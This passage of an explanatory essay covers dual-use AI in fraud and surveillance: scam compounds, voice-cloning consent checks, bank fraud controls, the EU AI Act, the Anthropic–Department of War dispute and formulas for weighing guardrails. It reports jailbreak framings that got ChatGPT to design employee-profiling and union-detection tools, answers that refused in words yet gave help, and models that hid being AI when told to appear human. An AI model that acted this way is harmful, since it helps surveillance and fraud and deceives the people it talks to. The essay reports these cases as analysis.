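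The same team interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors forced to work there. The team began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people it interviewed from then on described using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. About 87% of the staff in one operation worked on making contact and building trust, the work AI could most easily take over. The main obstacle to automating it was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. Only senior staff handled the final stage, taking the victims' money.

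### What developers see

Developers have different evidence about fraud because they can examine what their users type. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance-baiting network that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their social media posts about golf. The operators used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and to make it less obvious that a non-native speaker had written them. Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat-intelligence engineering, told reporters in October 2025 that the misuse it had disrupted brought "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. This is only mildly reassuring for fraud, which was already profitable and can reach more people if it becomes cheaper.

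OpenAI (2025) estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others used it to run them. On a separate page, OpenAI reports that people use it to identify scams millions of times a month. A model that refused to discuss scam messages would fail these potential victims, who often paste in the very text that a filter might block.

The ratio counts uses, so it does not measure the balance of benefit and harm. One scam script can reach thousands of people, while one check protects a single person. The true ratio is probably lower, because OpenAI can easily recognise someone who asks "Is this a scam?" but not a swindler who asks for a warmer translation. "Up to" also makes three to one the top of the estimate.

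### Proof of consent for a cloned voice

A voice-cloning company, unlike a text generator, can ask for evidence that the speaker agreed. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) tested how well six companies did this. The researchers easily cloned a colleague's voice from publicly available audio with four of the products, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These companies asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

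The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, required someone to speak before they would create a clone. According to NBC Miami, the researchers easily got round Resemble AI's check, but Descript's, which required a recorded statement of consent, was somewhat effective. Its main weakness was that a clone from another service might pass it, so one company's lax check can undermine a stricter check elsewhere.

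The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) examined Speechify again sixteen months later. By then the company asked users to read a script aloud, but the complaint alleges that the company didn't verify what they said or whose voice it was. The testers also entered well-known scam scripts, including one in which a grandchild begs for $5,000 bail, and report that the product voiced all of them. This is an advocacy group's case against one company, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of several products. If the account is right, the script check may be worse than no check, because it gives people false reassurance.

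Banning tools like Speechify would also harm honest customers, who use it to listen to text they would struggle to read. Its founder started it to help with his own dyslexia.

A working consent check stops a stranger from using a company's service to clone a voice he found on social media, but he can still clone it with software on his own computer. The check also can't show what an authorised clone will later be made to say. It fails some of the people with the best claim to the technology, such as patients who have already lost their speech and can't read out a consent statement. Their families may have only old recordings. A company could handle such cases through a hospital or speech therapist who knows the patient.

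Brookman recommends further measures, such as taking a payment card so that investigators can trace a clone to its maker, and blocking phrases common in scams. A phrase filter would probably catch the bail script but would miss "Gran, it's me, can you talk?" It might also block a charity recording examples to warn pensioners.

### Rules on impersonating named people

Companies can also refuse to imitate particular people. Biometric Update reports that one voice-cloning vendor blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. Such a list would help against faked celebrities and executives who recommend bogus investments. In the FBI's figures, AI-related investment losses were over a hundred times larger than losses from faked relatives, so blocking public figures' voices could matter more than protecting grandparents from those calls. But the investment losses also include scams run through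 AI-written chat, and the FBI doesn't say how much came from faked celebrities.

A list of blocked voices can't include every grandchild a scammer might impersonate. It also needs exceptions for people who license their voices, as Snoop Dogg has done with Speechify, and perhaps for satire.

The law has a similar gap. The FTC's Impersonation Rule, finalised in 2024, lets the agency seek refunds and civil penalties from people who pose as businesses or government bodies. By June 2026 the FTC had brought a dozen cases and obtained over $70 million for consumers, about 2% of what people reported losing to imposters in 2025 alone. The rule doesn't cover someone who poses as a private person's nephew, though ordinary fraud law does. Some states have gone further. The Consumer Federation of America cites laws in Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Washington against unauthorised AI impersonation or digital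 forgery.

Rules about identity also cover impersonation that never leads to a payment. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in phone calls that urged people not to vote. A Maryland school's athletic director reportedly faked a recording of the principal making racist remarks. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* mentions an impersonation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio. No bank could have intervened in the first two cases, because neither involved a request for money.

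### Provenance marks

A provenance mark is information attached to a recording or image that shows where it came from. Some marks identify AI-generated material. Google's image generator, for example, adds an invisible watermark that people can ask Google to check. Others identify authentic material. Under the C2PA standard, a camera adds a digital signature to a photograph, and each editing program adds another, so a viewer can trace the picture back to the camera.

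Rescorla thinks watermarks can't solve the problem, because people can remove them or use an open-weight model that never adds them. He prefers signatures on authentic material, since a scammer gains nothing by removing a mark that makes a file more believable. But few devices add these signatures, most software doesn't display them, and messaging apps and social networks often break them. As long as most authentic photographs have no signature, viewers can infer very little from a missing one.

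Marks can also damage trust in authentic material. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* reports that NIST found people distrust authentic content more when its provenance is marked incomplete or falsified than when it has no mark. People could distrust an authentic photograph for this reason if it lost part of its provenance record in a messaging app.

Against fraud, marks are most useful where a platform can check material before anyone sees it, such as a video advertisement in which a celebrity appears to recommend an investment. They do little for a grandmother who hears a fake voice on the phone and has no file to inspect. Software that tries to recognise fakes without a mark might help her in principle, but Rescorla reports that even the best detectors have extremely high error rates, and fraudsters can test their fakes against the detectors.

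### Detection across accounts

A developer that monitors accounts for fraud can look for shared payment details, repeated scripts or one user who maintains many romantic personas. These checks catch organised operations, which account for much of the harm. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks, but they want such work to be legally required rather than voluntary.

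Gressel and colleagues propose also monitoring how a conversation develops, for example looking for rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. But in their interviews, the scammers' senior staff take over when it's time to extract money, so the developer whose model wrote the affectionate messages may never see the financial ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that misuse usually involves more than one platform and sometimes more than one AI model. Companies could combine what they see, but they would have to share information about private conversations, most of them innocent. None of this monitoring would cover people who run an open-weight model themselves.

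Developers could also require a model to disclose that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks. In the romance-baiting study, three leading 2025 models never did so when instructed to appear human. This guardrail would have little effect on honest businesses, since a customer service bot rarely needs to deny being a bot. It would not help when a person copies the model's replies into the chat by hand, as the workers in the scam compounds did.

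### Checks by phone networks and banks

Phone companies can check the number behind a call using STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the caller's network digitally signs the number and the receiving network verifies the signature. This helps against scammers who make a bank's real number appear on the victim's screen. It doesn't help when a scammer calls from a genuine number and claims to have lost his phone to explain why the number is unfamiliar. It also doesn't cover calls through internet messaging apps. Rescorla suggests also identifying callers by name and showing more clearly which calls are unauthenticated.

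Banks are closest to the harm because they handle the payment. Their fraud systems learn a customer's usual payments and look for unusual ones, such as a large transfer to a new recipient. The bank doesn't need to know whether AI wrote the message that prompted the payment. These systems work well against a thief with a stolen card, but fraud is harder to detect when a swindler has persuaded the real customer to pay, because she logs in from her own phone and passes every identity check. The payment may still look unusual, but so can a legitimate one, such as the deposit on a first home.

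Warning a customer about a scam may not be enough. A grandparent in New York told Consumer Reports about going to the bank for $5,000 after a call from a supposed grandson. The teller said it was a scam, but the customer was sure of the voice and didn't believe her. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on a link in Heiding and Lermen's study had recently escaped a real scam because his bank declined the payment. Two anecdotes can't establish how often either measure works, but they suggest that a bank sometimes has to stop or delay a payment that its customer insists on making. A delay gives people time to ring the relative on a number they already have, but it also holds up payments for genuine emergencies.

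The payment method also affects who can stop a scam. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that bank payments accounted for the largest total losses, followed by cryptocurrency. In the FBI's figures, between $659 million and $742 million of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, depending on which of the report's tables one uses. A victim's bank may see only a transfer to a legitimate cryptocurrency exchange, and the exchange may be the last company able to stop the money before it reaches the scammer.

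## Both uses in surveillance

Surveillance is the systematic gathering of information about people to find them, follow them or predict what they will do. Banks check every payment for signs of fraud, which most of their customers welcome. Police use surveillance to solve crimes, employers to protect their secrets, and stalkers and secret police to control people. AI can help all of them, and some of those who use it to cause harm are acting within the law.

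### What AI makes cheap

For most of history, the cost of labour limited surveillance at least as much as the law did. Following one person around the clock takes a team of officers, and somebody has to watch the camera footage and read the letters. Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a tracking device on a car, that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were practical.

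AI can now do much of the watching, matching and summarising involved in surveillance. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to read one person's records and write a short profile. Profiling a city of a million people would keep 2,000 analysts busy for a year. If a model can write each profile for 50 cents, profiling the whole city would cost $500,000, which a large police force could afford. These figures are invented, but a fall in price like this can make it practical to watch everyone instead of a few suspects.

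In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a full picture of a person's life, for a very large number of people.

Cheap surveillance can still be inaccurate, and its errors matter more as it spreads. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) describes SKYNET, a US programme that analysed communications data from 55 million people to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. If one in 10,000 of them had such links, and the system flagged half of those people and only one in a thousand of the others, it would flag 2,750 people correctly and about 55,000 wrongly. There would be about twenty wrong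 flags for each correct one because so few of the people analysed had links to terrorism.

### The same search for opposite purposes

Face recognition software measures the features of a face and compares them with stored faces. Police looking for a missing child can compare her photograph with the faces on a railway station's cameras. They can use the same kind of comparison to list who attended a demonstration, by checking the faces there against a database of identity cards.

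A database built for one purpose can also be used later for another. Hussain notes that US immigration officers used face recognition to search for undocumented immigrants among photographs that drivers had supplied to get their licences.

A false match can be serious even when the purpose is legitimate. Hussain mentions that police in the United States arrested a Black man after a false match, and that live use in Britain has had high rates of false matches. The *Gender Shades* study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that commercial face-analysis systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. Those systems classified faces by sex instead of matching them, so the result is only indirect evidence about police searches.

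Models that summarise records can be put to both uses just as easily. A detective in a bribery case might use one to find the twenty emails that mention a payment among 40,000 seized. A security ministry could use the same model to read the public posts of a whole region and list the people most likely to join a strike. Unlike the detective, the ministry doesn't start with a suspected crime but searches the population for suspects.

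AI can also work out where somebody took a photograph. Journalists use this to check whether a video of an air strike was filmed in the town its uploader named. A stalker can use it to find a former partner's new home from a photo of the view from the window. In both cases the image shows a street and some rooftops, and a stalker can easily claim to be a journalist.

### Why identity checks do not settle the matter

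Hackers and fraudsters usually break the law and hide who they are, so identity checks can help a developer screen them out. Some developers run these checks before giving cybersecurity defenders fuller access. In surveillance, however, the harmful user may be a police force, a ministry or an employer that passes every check. The same police force might search for both missing children and protesters.

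Guardrails for such users have to limit what they do with the capability. In the child's case, a rule about purpose would let police search only for her. A rule about scale would confine the search to certain stations and days, and require police to delete the faces that don't match. For oversight, a judge would approve the search beforehand and an inspector could examine the logs afterwards. These limits are difficult to build into a model because it receives only the photographs and the request.

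### What ChatGPT would help to build

Hussain used 110 prompts to test how readily ChatGPT would help with surveillance. The prompts fell into seven categories based on earlier research into AI risks and reports of real surveillance systems. Half were direct requests in plain language, and half used jailbreaks, such as presenting the task as fiction or claiming official authority. Hussain entered each prompt in a fresh session on the free public website, without logging in, between March and May 2026, and reviewed every answer by hand.

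ChatGPT gave substantial help in response to 33 of the 55 direct prompts (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreak prompts (73%). The two sets of prompts asked for different things, so the difference between these rates doesn't measure the effect of jailbreaking. Hussain also repeated the 22 unsuccessful direct prompts with a standard jailbreak text in front, and eight of them succeeded. This is better evidence that jailbreaks help, although ChatGPT's answers vary and some of these prompts might have succeeded on a second try without it.

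| Category | Prompts that got substantial help |
|---|---|
| Systems that combine several methods, such as social credit scoring | 11 of 12 |
| Physical infrastructure, such as camera networks | 12 of 15 |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 12 of 17 |
| Inferring private traits, such as health or politics | 11 of 16 |
| Writing surveillance code | 11 of 17 |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 8 of 15 |
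| Disinformation and censorship | 8 of 18 |

The overall figure, 66%, probably overstates how often ChatGPT's guardrails fail. Hussain developed the prompts by trying them on ChatGPT and built the final jailbreaks from strategies that had already worked. Some of the requests were also reasonable. A transport authority might ask how to place cameras across a city, and a haulage firm might want to detect tired drivers. The study counted help with these requests as compliance, just as it did help with bugging a flat.

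The figure also doesn't show uplift. Free face-matching software existed long before ChatGPT, and a government can hire engineers. AI help probably matters more to a small employer or an abusive partner, who lacks the skills and staff.

Several answers would be hard to defend under any interpretation. When asked directly, ChatGPT designed a product for secretly profiling employees and estimating how likely each was to resign or make a formal complaint, though it added warnings about data protection law. When a request was disguised as a science-fiction story, it wrote a program that searched a company's network traffic for talk of forming a union and alerted managers. In the jailbreak set, 35 of the 40 helpful answers neither mentioned law, policy or ethics nor suggested a less intrusive method.

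Three of the 110 answers refused in words but still supplied code, and a fourth did so when Hussain repeated a prompt with the jailbreak text. The code did a narrower or safer version of the task. One program logged text messages on a single device, which could still help someone spy on a partner. Another produced aggregate statistics about court cases, and the harm in that is less obvious.

Refusals followed by written guidance can be just as misleading. When asked about suppressing protests, ChatGPT said it couldn't help identify dissidents, then described how a government would combine camera footage, phone data and social media to find the organisers. A developer who counts refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't help" would record this as a success. Hussain also had two other AI models grade the answers. The grades from one of them, GPT-5, matched the manual grades 84.5% of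 the time at first, and 92.7% when it was instructed to count help that came after a refusal.

### Closing the accounts of people who build surveillance tools

In February 2025, as Hussain recounts, OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would find human rights demonstrations on social media and report them to the Chinese authorities. Debugging is an ordinary use of ChatGPT, but the same users also had it translate announcements of protests and write sales pitches describing the tool's purpose.

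OpenAI announced more bans in October 2025, on accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies. Some users of these accounts had asked for proposals to monitor social media, and one wanted to track the travel of Uyghurs and other people labelled "high-risk".

These users exposed themselves by describing their aims. A more careful team would ask only for help with the code. According to news reports in 2025, the first tool itself seemed to use Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so the ban took away a useful coding assistant from its makers but probably didn't stop the tool from working. A ban is also a poor response to a lawful customer, such as an employer that monitors its staff as local law permits.

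### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists practices that the law prohibits outright. It has applied since February 2025, and it is a useful model for guardrail designers because it states the exceptions alongside the bans. Five of its bans bear most directly on surveillance:

| Banned practice | Exceptions |
|---|---|
| Live biometric identification at a distance, such as face recognition, by law enforcement in public places | Targeted searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; specific, imminent threats to life and real threats of terrorism; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
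| Building or expanding face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV | None |
| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, including some police work |
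| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |

The first ban limits the purpose and scale of face recognition and requires oversight. Police may use it to look for a missing child, but no exception lets them list the people at a peaceful march. They may search for a suspect only if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. These searches also need permission in national law, which each member state can decline to give.

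Before a search, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority. The approval must limit the time, area and people covered to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if it is refused. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone.

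The scraping ban instead prohibits a way of building a tool, whatever the tool is for. A company can't justify collecting millions of strangers' faces by promising to look for lost children. This makes the rule simpler to enforce, since an inspector can examine how the company built the database without judging each search. But the ban also prevents whatever good such a database might have done.

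The emotion ban can apply to one part of a product and not another. In response to one of Hussain's prompts, ChatGPT designed a system to monitor lorry drivers that both detected fatigue and inferred emotions. The Act's preamble says that fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion, and mentions detecting it in drivers to prevent accidents. A European haulage firm could therefore use the fatigue detector but would need a medical or safety reason to infer emotions.

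The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, left these bans in place. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026), it added two paragraphs to Article 5. The new bans cover non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, and have applied since 2 December. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the amended Act with the changes marked.

The ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, so a shop that scans its customers' faces is subject to other rules, mainly data protection law. The ban also covers only searches made live or without significant delay. Police who film a demonstration and search the recording the next day are using what the Act classifies as a high-risk system. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime and generally requires approval within 48 hours. But the amendment postponed the rules for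 such systems until December 2027, a delay that may matter more than the ban to someone who fears being identified after a march.

Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, which weakens the deterrent for the users with the most power to do harm. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that companies can still export systems the Act prohibits within the EU. The Act also doesn't apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

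### Anthropic and the US Department of War

In the United States, the AI supplier Anthropic tried to limit national security surveillance by contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the company's dispute with the Department of War, the name the Trump administration has used for the Department of Defense since September 2025.

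The Department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

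**Anthropic's case.** Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but argues that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. He thinks some of it is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI, and his main example is the purchased records. Anthropic also had a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and could choose another supplier, and he offered to help it switch.

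**The Department's case.** Sean Parnell, a Department spokesman, said in February 2026 that the Department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and called such surveillance illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Department objected to giving a company a veto over lawful government decisions. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces act, rather than unelected technology executives.

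The Department also had a practical concern. One of its officials said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. A commander can't safely depend on being able to reach a supplier. Lawfare adds that the government feared Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products. The commercial version of Claude had earlier refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The court found no sign that this was malicious, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

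Both sides say they oppose mass surveillance of Americans and seem closer than their language suggests, but they differ over what the phrase covers and who decides. If the Department means only surveillance that is already illegal, it could still profile millions of people from records it had lawfully bought. Anthropic wanted to rule that out, and the Department thought the decision belonged to elected officials. The Department's argument is serious, because a company that can forbid harmful uses could also forbid necessary ones. But leaving the decision to elected officials offers little protection in the years before a legislature acts.

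Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limit. According to the court, it couldn't see the Department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them. The restriction therefore relied on officials obeying the contract, or on someone reporting them if they didn't. The same facts weakened the Department's claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation.

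On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The law he first relied on defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. He also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

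Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had used two different laws, and the rulings conflict. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, but that the Department was free to pick another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

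ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. The California ruling remained in effect.

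On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

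Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't stop the government from using another company's model to profile Americans. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. In June, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) described proposed contract terms that would let the government freely use all the AI tools it buys. If those terms take effect, a supplier that wants to keep a limit on such profiling would have to give up government work, and a binding limit would have to come from Congress or the courts.

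## Deciding whether a capability needs a guardrail

Dual use alone doesn't justify a guardrail, since kitchen knives and cars are also dual-use. A designer needs an argument that can justify a guardrail for some capabilities and not for others.

### The argument from dual use

The usual argument that dual use makes guardrails necessary has four premises:

1. The helpful skill and the harmful skill cannot be separated.
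2. Some users intend harm.
3. The system gives those users uplift.
4. Other barriers will not stop enough of the harm.

Developers can sometimes separate a model's harmful skills from its useful ones. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, which probably took away little that most honest users needed. A company that runs a drug-discovery model could withhold any molecule above a certain predicted toxicity, with exceptions for researchers who work on antidotes. The skills are much harder to separate when a model finds software flaws, because defenders and attackers want the same answer. When developers can't separate the skills, they have more reason to restrict access, but any restriction also takes something useful away from honest people.

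**Harmful intent.** Nearly every product with a million users has some who intend harm, so knowing that such users exist rarely helps a designer decide which capabilities need guardrails. The number of them matters more. A public chatbot certainly has some, since Anthropic and OpenAI have closed accounts used by spies and scammers. A model supplied only to a dozen hospital laboratories may have none.

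**Uplift.** Whether a model gives attackers more help than they could get elsewhere changes as models improve. In *Public Safety* (2024), NTIA judged that no existing model gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It also thought the added risk in cybersecurity was unclear, partly because attackers already had free tools and might not bother to learn new ones. NTIA warned that models with much better multi-step reasoning might be more dangerous, and today's models reason far better than those of 2024. NTIA's cybersecurity assessment is out of date now that OpenAI's two Astra models have broken into Zero Energy, the well-secured test network.

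**Other barriers** vary most from one harm to another. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon needs ingredients, equipment and practical skill as well as a design. A scammer still has to get a payment past a bank. But governments have no good defence against a nuclear weapon in flight, so they try to stop people from acquiring one.

The argument that a capability needs a guardrail requires a fifth premise, that the guardrail prevents more harm than it causes. Even if the other four premises are true, a filter that stopped one thief in a hundred and half of all honest customers would do more harm than good.

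### The trade-off between misuse and use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a method for testing that fifth premise. They start from what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones. To assess this tradeoff, they multiply two ratios.

The value ratio compares all the harm from misuse with all the benefit from legitimate use:

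*value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)*

The targetedness ratio measures how well the guardrail hits misuse and spares everything else:

*targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the uses)*

If the product is above 1, the guardrail prevents more harm than it costs in lost benefit. (One sentence in the paper defines the targetedness ratio upside down. The equation is the version that fits the argument.)

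In a made-up example, misuse of a capability does half as much harm as legitimate use does good, so the value ratio is 0.5. Blocking everyone has a targetedness ratio of 1, so the product of the two ratios is 0.5 and the block isn't worthwhile. But a filter that blocked 60% of misuses and only 3% of legitimate uses would have a targetedness ratio of 20 and a product of 10. A precise enough guardrail can therefore be worthwhile even for a capability that does more good than harm.

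Harm and benefit both include effects on other people. Anderljung and Hazell point out that society is less able to scrutinise advanced models if developers shut academics out of them. Preventing misuse can also make a technology more useful. They cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. With that much spam, few people would use email.

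Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to limit the damage from a misuse or punish it afterwards, because people then know more about what happened. A developer sees only a request for an exploit, while the police may know whose computer it was used on. Late measures can also give companies a reason to prevent harm. For example, US law lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which encourages card companies to invest in security.

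They think restricting the capability itself is more likely to be justified when late measures fall short, when the harm is large, and when the restriction can be targeted. The extreme case is a tool with hardly any good uses, such as DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothing in photographs. A designer has little to weigh there, because getting rid of the tool altogether sacrifices little of value.

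### A simple rule

For a single kind of request, a designer can reduce the trade-off to one comparison. Restrict when:

*p × u × H > (1 − p) × B*

Here *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *u* is the uplift, *H* is the harm if a malicious person succeeds, and *B* is the benefit lost when the guardrail blocks a legitimate request. The left side is the expected added harm from an average request, and the right side is the expected benefit lost by blocking it. This is Anderljung and Hazell's trade-off for the bluntest guardrail, which blocks every request of that kind.

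Suppose people ask a model for help with exploits for a certain make of industrial controller. The figures here are invented. One request in 10,000 is malicious, the model raises a malicious person's chance of success by one percentage point, a successful attack costs $10 million, and a blocked legitimate user loses $5 worth of time. In a million requests, 100 are malicious, and the model's help leads to one extra successful attack, which does $10 million of harm. Blocking all the requests would cost legitimate users just under $5 million, so the developer should restrict this help.

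If a rival offers a similar tool to anyone, most attackers could manage without the developer's model, so its uplift falls to 0.001 and the expected harm falls to $1 per request. The developer should then allow the requests.

| Invented case | Uplift | Benefit lost per blocked legitimate request | Expected harm per request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival tool | 0.01 | $5 | $10 | Restrict |
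| Only attackers can switch to a rival tool | 0.001 | $5 | $1 | Allow |
| Attackers and honest users can both switch | 0.001 | $0.50 | $1 | Restrict |

In the last row, honest users can switch to the rival tool too, so a block harms them less and the decision may change back. The decision depends on who can switch more easily. A criminal can run a model of doubtful origin on a rented server, but a hospital's security team may need months of approval to do the same. In that case the middle row is closer to the truth, and a block mainly hurts the hospital.

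The designer doesn't need to know every figure precisely. If the other figures in the first row stay the same, the two sides are equal at an uplift of half a percentage point. A study showing that the uplift is clearly above or below that would be enough to decide whether the capability needs a guardrail.

"Allow" also means only that a total block isn't worthwhile. To assess a selective guardrail, the designer multiplies the left side by the share of malicious requests the guardrail catches and the right side by the share of legitimate requests it blocks. In the middle row, a filter that caught 80% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones would prevent 80 cents of harm per request for about 25 cents of lost benefit. But such a filter is possible only if the developer can see a difference between the two kinds of request.

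### Where the rule strains

The rule depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Malicious users hide, so a developer can count only those it catches. If the true share in the first case could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the expected harm per request ranges from $100 to 10 cents. The break-even point, about one in 20,000, falls inside that range, so the developer still has to investigate whether the true share is above or below it.

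It may also be unclear which requests count as malicious. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that "misuse" is a contentious and political concept, so they discuss only cases that most people would consider harmful. This approach works reasonably well for bank fraud but badly for a police force that searches for both missing children and protesters, because people disagree about which of its searches are harmful.

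Catastrophes are a different problem because a very rare event can account for most of the average harm. Suppose a typical successful attack costs $1 million, but one in 100,000 costs $1 trillion. The average is then $11 million, nearly all of it from an event that may never have happened. If the true rate is one in a million, the average drops to $2 million. With the other figures in the first row unchanged, the expected harm falls from $11 to $2 per request, and the developer should allow the capability instead of restricting it. Experience with ordinary attacks, however extensive, would not show which rate is right.

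*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern. That is enough reason to consider such an attack when deciding whether a capability needs a guardrail, but it doesn't establish how likely the attack is.

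An average also treats many small losses as equal to one enormous loss. Society can recover from many stolen deposits, but perhaps not from a pandemic. For harms of that size, a designer can reasonably restrict a capability even when the calculation slightly favours allowing it. Anderljung and Hazell add that severe harm justifies spending more on the guardrail, so that it blocks fewer honest people.

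The rule also adds together gains and losses that belong to different people. The engineer saves $5 worth of time, but a factory owner who never agreed to the risk bears the loss if the factory stops. The developer earns money from the engineer and usually pays nothing to the factory, so it would restrict too little if it counted only its own revenue and costs. Other people can also benefit. When an engineer finds and reports a flaw, everyone who uses the controller is safer, so the benefit is worth far more than $5. A designer should include both the harms and the benefits to other people, even if only as rough guesses.

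### If defenders gain more than attackers

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that broad restrictions on AI's cyber skills make people less safe. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can have AI check it before anyone else has access to it.

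Saxe thinks attackers have less to gain from AI than defenders do. Skilled and well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, so better tools change little for them. Defenders are losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. As evidence, he points out that AI has been able to write deceptive messages for several years without completely transforming attackers' operations.

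He also thinks restrictions on closed models, which run only on the developer's servers, mostly keep good tools from defenders rather than attackers. Attackers prefer not to use a service where a company's staff can watch and block them. They can instead take an open-weight model that is only a few months behind, strip out its refusals and train it further in hacking.

In the rule's terms, Saxe believes that uplift is small. He also believes that the benefit lost is large, because one repaired flaw can protect millions of people. If the benefit lost in the first invented case were $50 per blocked request instead of $5, the developer should allow the requests.

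Saxe accepts some guardrails. He wants closed models to be widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He fears that otherwise much of the democratic world will let models under the Chinese government's indirect control run commands on its servers, which he considers a much greater danger than attackers using American open models.

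Events since he wrote in July have weakened parts of this case. He cited the absence of any crisis, but the NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Some of those attackers used commercial models, as the GTG-1002 spies had done, so attackers don't avoid closed models as much as he supposes. But their methods were familiar, which fits his view that AI has mostly improved existing tactics.

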